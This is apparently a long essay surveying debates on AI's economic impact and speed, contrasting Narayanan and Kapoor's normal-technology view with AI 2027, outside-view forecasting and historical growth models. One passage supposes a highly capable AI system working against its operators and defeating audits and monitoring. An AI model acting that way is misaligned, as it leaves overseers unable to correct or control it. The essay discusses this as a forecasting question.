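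Acemoglu's multiplication is fine, but his inputs now look much too low. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is only one kind of AI. The 27% averages the results of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, that tested tools from the early 2020s. He also left out new kinds of products and AI's effect on scientific research, because he didn't expect either to matter much within ten years. Economists sometimes distinguish general-purpose technologies from inventions that make research more productive, such as the compound microscope. AI seems to be both, and his formula covers only its role as a general-purpose technology.

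Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel showed in 2024 how much depends on these choices. They put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about as much as he expected over ten years, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. They also estimated the gain by comparing AI with the spread of electricity in the 1920s and of computers in the late 1990s, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. The forecast based on electricity is more than ten times as high as Acemoglu's, but still far below explosive growth.

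Acemoglu's forecast therefore only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He predicted a small effect over ten years, while they expect a very large one over several decades, and they place their expectations for AI's effect on jobs towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. They also cite a calculation that Americans' use of generative AI in August 2024 might already have raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are roughly as large as Acemoglu's total for the decade, although he used a different measure of productivity.

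### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and a new species because they think it focuses on intelligence, while AI's impact depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They also doubt that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that humans are powerful because of their mastery of tools, not their biology. They see AI as another tool, so they think progress in AI can make people more capable too.

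This is close to the cultural explanation of human dominance, but it doesn't show that power will stay with people, because an AI system can use tools too. Kapoor answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with him, that even a capable system has real-world power only if people and institutions choose to give it that power. That is true at the start, but firms often have good commercial reasons to do so, and the choice may be hard to reverse once they depend on the system.

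Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most tasks. It did so in chess because chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but they think most tasks don't. Many outcomes are partly random, and no amount of intelligence removes this "irreducible error". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

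Members of the AI Futures Project, in a reply written with the blogger Scott Alexander, agree that there must be some limit but see no reason for it to be at the human level. The best forecasters in 1980 would have been professional pundits. Philip Tetlock's research later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with statistical tools then did better still. An observer at any of those times could have mistaken the current record for the limit. On whether intelligence is well defined, they say the question of whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein may have no answer, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

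Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the improvement in human forecasting supports their view, because it came from tools and training. They expect AI to help human forecasters too, which should keep the gap between people and AI small. This argument holds as long as people add something to what AI can do alone. In chess, a strong program now gains little or nothing from a human partner, and nobody knows how many other tasks will end up the same way.

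If most tasks don't end up like chess, people will still have work, but it will be different. Narayanan predicts in his slides that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. His precedent is the industrial revolution, when machines took over most physical labour and the meaning of work changed almost completely. He also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology jobs to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the expected growth to radiologists still being better than AI at something.

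For safety, this plan relies on people auditing AI systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks this will work for systems of roughly human ability and may provide valuable time. It doubts that the same methods would stop a much more capable system that was working against its operators. It compares the two situations to protecting an email account from ordinary criminals and protecting it from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service.

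### The reply on speed

About two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In its reply to the essay, the project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors had started using ChatGPT on their own while hospitals were still struggling with sepsis software. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

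Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for mundane jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. They argue that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what.

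The reply is weaker on self-driving cars. Its argument is that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so no law of nature requires twenty years, and a system that learned more efficiently from experience would need less of it. But the teenager has already spent many years learning how objects and people move. The comparison shows that faster learning is possible, though it is little evidence of when AI will manage it.

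The best argument for *AI 2027* is that its scenario may need only a few users. It depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they could automate their research, it would hardly matter that most hospitals and law firms were years behind. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, which is a large omission in an argument about control.

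Slow diffusion matters most for economic growth, since national output depends on what millions of firms do. It is much less reassuring about danger, because one laboratory or one army may be enough to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much, and that someone could consistently believe one and not the other.

### Where the two camps agree

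In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They reported this in November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk Magazine. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply.

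The signatories also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this. They think such a system could come only from long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

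Both camps think alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, is unsolved. They oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems and think a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

Since both camps expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 is little evidence for either. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that by November 2026 AI had produced a computer-checked proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. People still chose and checked some of this work, and mathematics, unlike much of science, needs no laboratory. But both camps were too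 cautious, by more than two years, about what AI could discover.

### A view with a condition attached

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but still under human control, and they see no point in trying to predict what comes after it. They argue that people at the dawn of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

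The AI Futures Project asked how long that period would last. Going by Narayanan and Kapoor's industrial analogy, it guessed 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification. It thinks the true figure is much lower, but argues that even a problem for the next generation deserves some preparation now. The analogy also counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody in 1780 could have predicted the world that mattered most to people born in 1900.

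Their statements about recursive self-improvement have become more openly conditional. The guide says their framework holds even if AI can improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI. A better AI design doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner or change a law. Yet a footnote says the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is "more likely" if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) included the exception in his main claim, calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

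The normal-technology view is therefore a conditional forecast, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely its condition is. Thompson reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. Someone could accept that figure and still think there was a 50% chance that outside limits would keep the effects gradual. The chance that the normal view is right would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Someone who thought those limits would almost certainly fail would put it near 40%. So the strength of the outside limits matters at least as much as the date when AI begins to improve itself.

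There may also be no clear moment when the exception starts to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, and the AI Futures Project expects no sudden jump either. Its curves are continuous but become extremely steep, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. If the critics are right, the beginning of recursive self-improvement would look like this, with faster progress but no discontinuity. The acceleration could also level off as other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

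Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Narayanan, but thinks their arguments show at most that the AI 2027 camp is wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower, superhuman systems less powerful and the transformation more gradual than that camp expects. He considers none of the arguments he knows decisive, and says the best of them don't dispute the direction of change. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but grants that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI could eventually automate most of the cognitive tasks people do now.

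## The case that no precedent is fair

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that electricity may stop being a good guide once AI improves itself. Yudkowsky (2005) goes further and denies that any past event is close enough to forecast from. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, he told Hanson that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed". Such data come from the same source and don't affect one another, like repeated throws of one die. Electricity, farming and the rise of humans have no common source, so Yudkowsky regards any comparison between them and AI as an analogy, even if it looks statistical. He suspected that people usually choose the analogy after settling on the answer. He also thought nobody could reliably predict when AI would arrive.

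### Where the outside view works

The outside view became well regarded because it worked on repetitive tasks. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they reported having done in the past. Their past record was a better guide than their plans because each new essay is much like the last.

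Kahneman's textbook team had an obvious reference class too. Yudkowsky's test in 2005 was whether a forecaster could ask an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. But even Fox, who knew the record of similar teams, didn't use it until Kahneman asked. Replying the same day, Hanson (2005) quoted Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's warning that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar cases. He thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be much better.

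Yudkowsky set out the limits of both methods in a 2008 dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon although nobody had done it before, because they understood the parts well enough to calculate how the whole would behave. Nobody can calculate how late a textbook will be, but a forecaster can look at how long other textbooks took. When a process is new and poorly understood, a forecaster can neither calculate the outcome nor learn from similar cases.

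In the dialogue, the character Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself. Plato's best reply is that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available. Someone who has only ever seen humans sleep might reasonably guess that a cat sleeps for eight hours. Cats sleep much longer, but eight hours is a better guess than a random number.

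### When the causes change

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. This seemed to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from a period when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and took them into account, and the old trade-off shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded more generally that a pattern observed under one policy may fail under another. To predict the effect of a change, economists need to model the causes that the change doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

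Yudkowsky argues that all past growth came from human brains of essentially the same design. If AI systems did the research and could improve themselves, a main cause of past growth rates would have changed.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once showed him a chart in which the trend continued at the same pace even after computers had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why computers that powerful would design chips no faster than people do. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the designers became more capable. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match.

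The opposite extrapolation is just as simple. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes four and a half. The series adds up to 36 months. If the researchers speed up continuously, and S is their speed relative to the start, S has a growth rate of

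k × S, where k = ln 2 / 18 per month.

This is the superexponential equation from the first section with B equal to 1, and S becomes infinite after about 26 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these figures, since physical limits would intervene. He concludes only that chips would improve faster than they did under human designers.

He also acknowledges the obvious objection that, unlike transistors, the "difficulty" of improving a chip and the "knowledge" of its designers can't be counted, and that a different invented curve would give a different answer. He replies with the extreme case of a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that such a mind would still need 18 months for its next chip.

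That works well for minds a million times faster, and less well for AI that makes research 1.5 or 2 times faster, when factories and experiments may still limit the pace. The Lucas critique also doesn't show what will replace a broken pattern. Economists needed a theory of expectations to explain which way the Phillips curve would move. Forecasting AI would similarly require a theory of how much progress each improvement in the researchers brings, which Yudkowsky himself called an open problem in 2013. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong, though he denied that this made reference classes a better choice.

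### Reference class tennis

Even people who accept the outside view disagree about which cases to use. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, grouped a coming "singularity" with the great changes in growth rates and inferred that another such change might be overdue. In 2010 a member of the online forum LessWrong, posting as taw, argued that belief in the singularity belonged with all past beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which by taw's count had a success rate of zero.

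Hanson and taw both claimed to be taking the outside view, and both were suspicious of anyone who wanted to look further. According to Yudkowsky, taw accused people who reached a different answer of taking the inside view. Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, and reminded them of people who had said the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies. Yudkowsky thought they were using a disputed choice of cases as a reason to stop arguing.

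He called the dispute "reference class tennis", but offered one comparison himself. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, where anyone who had expected things to go on as before would have been badly wrong. He then declined to argue over precedents any further, pointing out that whatever happens, people will be able to pick a matching precedent afterwards and say AI resembled it all along. They will choose the origin of life if an AI rapidly improves itself, farming if the whole economy speeds up, and the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

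Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, gives two reference classes for judging whether AI will kill everyone. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has wiped out humanity. About a dozen times, one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the successor always wiped out its predecessor.

| Who proposed it | Reference class | Cases in it | What it implies for AI |
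|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | No new world |
| Hanson | Transitions to faster growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | A much faster economy |
| Kurzweil | Computer hardware | Successive generations of chips | Steady exponential progress |
| Yudkowsky, as a parody | Changes in how complex designs arise | Origin of life, human design | A complete break with the past |
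| Alexander, for argument's sake | Major inventions | About a hundred since farming | About 0% chance of extinction |
| Alexander, for argument's sake | More intelligent successor species | About a dozen | About 100% chance of extinction |

Some of the conflict between taw and Hanson is only apparent, because they were answering different questions. taw's reference class consists of predictions, so it is evidence about how far to trust people who predict a new world. Hanson's includes only transitions that happened, so it may help estimate how large another one would be, but it can't show how often an expected transition fails to arrive.

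The success rate of zero is also less decisive than it looks. Farming and industry did bring new worlds, and a slightly different reference class would include anyone who foresaw industrialisation. Even a perfect record of failure doesn't imply a probability of zero. If 100 prophecies have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. A chance that small is a reason to require good evidence for a prophecy, but not to ignore such evidence.

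### How well tested the ideas are

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson objected to being described as someone who wanted to end the argument, since he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's case and had offered much more than a projection from past jumps. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. Inside views, he said, rely on more hidden features and longer chains of inference than outside views, which mostly use surface features already known to be useful. He asked Yudkowsky what words such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when predicting with them.

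Their disagreement about brain emulations is a good example. Hanson modelled an economy with huge numbers of copied human minds, because researchers know a great deal about how human minds work. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities, which were faster, larger or better designed minds. He expected each of these to matter more than the number of minds, since no quantity of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work. Hanson answered that every model leaves out important factors, and that he had never called these negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that leaving them out would predictably make the forecast too low. He is probably right about the direction, since faster or better researchers are very unlikely to slow research down, but neither had a tested way to estimate the size of the effect.

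A forecaster who rejects every precedent is left with theories of this kind and little to check them against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that inside-view models may share the same errors, so agreement between them may be weak evidence. It recommends base rates from technology in general as an independent check. Forecasters can also use several imperfect reference classes at once, although the resulting estimates may vary enormously. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 this way, and the results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

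Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call extinction from AI "an event like no other". They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and events that look unique can often be compared with others. In an example they quote from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far more unusual than Tetlock's examples.

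A precedent can be fair for one question about AI and useless for another. Narayanan and Kapoor can compare AI to electricity because there are many past cases of firms reorganising around a new technology, but there are none of people losing control of a machine more capable than themselves. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. However, a government that leaves AI unrestricted has also implicitly made a judgment about that risk.

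### The record of "this time is different"

An anonymous essay, *But AI is Different*, makes the sceptic's case against dismissing precedents. When told that people have controlled dangerous populations before, believers in AI risk answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told of a bottleneck, they answer that enough intelligence would find a way around it. The essay objects that no evidence from the past or from present systems can count against their claims, because they can always imagine a future system that is different enough. It also notes that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and asks why armchair arguments about an unprecedented machine should do better.

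This is a fair warning, but the essay gives no count of how often such arguments have failed. In 2005 Hanson had proposed making one by collecting events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before, and seeing what fraction of them happened. Yudkowsky replied that no ready-made list existed, so whoever compiled it would have to decide which predictions belonged, and would probably remember the ones that suited their thesis. He asked why not use predictions by people whose names end in N. His worry about bias is reasonable, but a published list with rules fixed in advance would still be better evidence than an impression that such claims usually fail.

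Parts of the claim can also be tested. The essay says current systems show no recursive self-improvement. METR judges that AI itself probably caused most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models, which is evidence against the essay's statement but doesn't prove that the acceleration will continue.

People who expected less from AI have a poor recent record too. According to AI Impacts, Hanson's outside view was that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that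 both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Those results mostly concern test scores, so they are weak evidence of how far AI will change the world.

### Uncertain, or extreme?

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from a premise similar to Yudkowsky's claim that no precedent is fair. In passages that Alexander quotes, Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring and nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so people should "take the plunge". Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He argues that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax.

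The lack of a fair precedent wouldn't be a reason to expect the worst either. Alexander says that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" can't all have a 50% chance, since at most one of them can be true. Alexander makes much the same objection to people who list a hundred possible outcomes and give each a 1% chance. He based his own 33% estimate of extinction risk on how AI might behave, not on the lack of precedents.

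Less trust in precedents should widen the range of outcomes a forecast covers. Suppose someone thinks explosive growth has a 1% chance if the modern economic record is a good guide and a 30% chance if it isn't. If they are 80% sure that the record is a good guide, their overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7%. That is seven times what it would be if they trusted the record completely, but explosive growth remains unlikely. If they stopped trusting the record altogether, their estimate would be 30%, and they would still need to justify that number. Losing trust in the record should also raise their estimate of a collapse or a long stagnation.

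A forecaster needs a positive argument to show that something is likely and not just possible, such as Yudkowsky's argument about researchers who run on their own chips. The lack of precedents removes one objection to that argument but isn't evidence for it.

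## Whether economic history shows jumps, steady acceleration or one break

One argument for explosive growth comes from the historical growth record. Hanson divided that record into separate modes with sudden jumps between them. Other researchers see a single curve that has been getting steeper since people began to farm, and others see one break, around the industrial revolution. If the growth rate has nearly always risen with the size of the economy, the fairly steady growth of recent decades is the exception, and a return to acceleration would be unsurprising, but if the growth rate changed only once, there is no earlier pattern of acceleration to return to.

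### The equation that reached infinity in November 2026

The idea that growth accelerated steadily began with population data. In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. In its equation, the percentage growth rate rises with population raised to some power. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the best-fitting power is about 1, so a population twice as large has about twice the percentage growth rate.

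With a power of 1, population doubles whenever the time left until it becomes infinite halves. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the next doubling would take 33. By 2016 a doubling would take about five years, and by the end of 2025 about six months, as Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The curve was accurate for three decades, but its later predictions were far too high. In 1994, halfway to the date, there were slightly more people than it predicted. The world had 5.6 billion people then, with about 32 years left, so the curve implied around 180 billion with one year left. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual number at about 8.3 billion. By 2023, population was growing by only about 0.9% a year.

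In 1994 population was already growing too slowly to stay on the curve, at 1.5% a year instead of the required 3.1%. The total was still on schedule because population had grown faster than the curve required in the 1960s and early 1970s, so the warning was visible only in the growth rate.

The failure of von Foerster's equation is evidence against the curve rather than his judgment, because he never expected infinitely many people. *Time* reported that he was using the equation to get attention, and quoted his remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down, much as a thermostat holds down temperature.

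### More people, more ideas

Roodman explains why von Foerster and colleagues chose their equation. Two separate groups that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% combined, so exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. Once people copy each other's innovations, a large population can grow faster than a small one.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built this idea into a model of economic growth. It has the same loop between people, ideas and output that Karnofsky's duplicator would restore. More output leads to more people because Kremer assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until the average person is living at subsistence again.

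Suppose the amount of land is fixed and output is A × P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is population. If output per person always returns to the same level, A must be proportional to P^(1/3), so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Suppose also that everyone is equally likely to have an idea that improves technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to P, and so is the growth rate of population. This is the superexponential equation with B equal to 1. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount to technology, the growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3), which still rises with population.

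Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B were 1.03 and 1.22, close to von Foerster's figure.

The demographic transition broke this loop. Women averaged 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. The effect is visible in Roodman's figures. Between AD 1 and 1820, the world's population grew sixfold while average income rose by only half. Between 1960 and 2019, population grew 2.5-fold and average income 3.5-fold.

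Growth can continue after the loop stops, because countries can put a larger share of their people into research. But if ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady.

### Roodman's curve

Roodman circulated his paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. He studied output instead of population because he thought output was a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 with a gross world product of $73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars).

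As in the earlier equations, the growth rate varies with output to the power B. Roodman added a small constant rate of depreciation and, more importantly, random shocks with lasting effects. For example, a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly in the next. He simulated many alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. In one, output reached infinity by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

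His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so values from about 0.45 to 0.65 are plausible. At 0.55, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Half of the simulated histories that start from actual output in 2019 reach infinite output by 2047. Economists call this an explosion, and in the model it is practically certain to happen eventually.

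The date depends quite heavily on which data go in.

| Data used | Estimate of B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BC, with roughly every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BC, with roughly every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

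Roodman mildly prefers the last row. It leaves out the time before language, and he suspected that short-term fluctuations in the yearly data were pulling B down. The explosion date also depends on where the data end. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, so the next 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later. With De Long's output figures, also stopped in 2000, the date was 2022.

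Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could go down as well as up. In one of his simulations, he added natural resources that production depletes, and output took off and then collapsed to zero.

### How much time the curve leaves

A simple rule shows how far the fitted curve has moved from the actual economy. Write the growth rate as g = s × y^B, where y is output. If y grows at the rate g, then g itself grows at the rate B × g, so the yearly change in g is B × g². It follows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so

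time left = 1 / (B × g).

At 3% growth, 1/g is about 33. If it falls by 0.55 a year, it reaches zero, the point at which growth becomes infinite, in about 61 years. Roodman's median date of 2047 is only 28 years after 2019. For 1/g to reach zero by then at the same rate of decline, the economy would have had to grow by about 6.5% in 2019, but it grew by 2.9%.

The gap arises because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. The world economy is now very large, so the model predicts very fast growth. Von Foerster's curve had almost the same problem in 1994, when the population was the size the curve predicted but was growing at half the predicted rate.

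Growth may have been unusually low for a few decades because of bad luck, which the model allows for, and it may catch up with the curve. But even the 61-year figure assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately. I would therefore treat 2047 as a description of past growth, not as a forecast.

### The surprise in 1820

Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution fit the curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, he reports in his account for Coefficient Giving.

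One such result isn't very remarkable, since a one-in-twenty event should happen occasionally. But Roodman repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the earlier surprises to the data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of output being that high at all three dates would be about 1 in 1,000. His four data points since 1990 were all surprisingly low. Growth was therefore too fast for the curve in the nineteenth century and has been too slow for it recently, which roughly fits a jump followed by a plateau. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

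### Garfinkel's objection to the early data

The case for a smooth curve depends on growth already accelerating before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for evidence of this and found very little. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

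Roodman's series has similar problems. He had no income figures for most dates before 1500, so he assumed that average income rose and fell with population. Most of his early output figures are therefore population figures multiplied by a number that hardly changes. The assumption also makes average income drop slightly after the Black Death, although historians think that income in Europe rose.

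Evidence of acceleration before 1500 can depend on one guess, the level of output in AD 1. In Roodman's series, output grew by an average of 0.039% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.083% from then until 1500, so the growth rate seems to have doubled. If output in AD 1 was 75% higher than his estimate, the two rates become 0.045% and 0.046%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of 75% is within the margin Roodman used for population in AD 1 when he decided how much weight to give each figure.

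Garfinkel also estimated the same power, which he called b, from the population data himself. With data from 10,000 BC to 1700, his range for b was about −0.2 to 0.5. That includes zero, so he couldn't rule out constant growth. Giving more weight to longer intervals produced a clearly positive b, but mostly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without it, b was not clearly above zero until about the time of the industrial revolution.

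When the data include the last three centuries, the test always produces a positive b, meaning that growth rises with population. Garfinkel pointed out that it would do so even if the world had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by exactly 2% a year since. Kremer's result on the full data therefore can't distinguish a long acceleration from one break. Roodman's statistical tests have a similar limitation, because they mainly reject constant growth throughout history, which hardly anyone in this dispute believes happened.

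Archaeologists have more recent population estimates, based on how many remains they can date to each period. These often show the population growing rapidly when intensive farming began in a region, then levelling off or falling. Garfinkel thought the estimates fitted the smooth curve rather poorly, but he also thought there was about a one in three chance that they were useless for settling the question.

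He also found the population-and-ideas loop hard to reconcile with what historians say about Britain. China had about 30 times as many people, yet Britain and its neighbours produced most of the key inventions. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised British wages, and that expensive workers and cheap coal there made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. On such accounts, Britain crossed a threshold and other countries then copied it.

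### What Christiano and Roodman replied

Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued for gradual AI progress, conceded in a comment on Garfinkel's post that the population data for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to support the smooth curve. But he thought this only removed one piece of evidence and returned people to their earlier beliefs, which he thought should have favoured continuous acceleration.

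His reason was that a model with more parameters, or adjustable numbers, will nearly always fit better, so a good fit is less impressive. Given the starting level of output, a sum of three exponentials needs six parameters, compared with four for Roodman's model: three growth rates, two numbers for the relative sizes of the modes, and one for the size of the random shocks. Christiano added that people take the three-mode model seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in distinct revolutions, which rests on the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel was criticising.

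This is a fair objection to Hanson's modes, but it works less well against a single break. A model with one growth rate before a certain date and another after it also needs only four numbers: the two rates, the date and the size of the shocks. The main weakness of the single-break model is that growth didn't change suddenly. The averages below come from Roodman's series.

| Period | Average yearly growth of gross world product |
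|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% |

Growth rose for about 250 years after 1700, with one dip around the world wars. Christiano thought this strongly favoured continuous acceleration, since it happened in the only period with reasonably good data. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could easily take centuries, especially across the whole world. He also thought potatoes and maize from the Americas had given population a one-off boost at the start of the period. Continuous acceleration and a slow shift to industry both fit the rise. The table's figures after 1973 fit continuous acceleration less well, because growth was slower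 than before even though the economy more than quadrupled.

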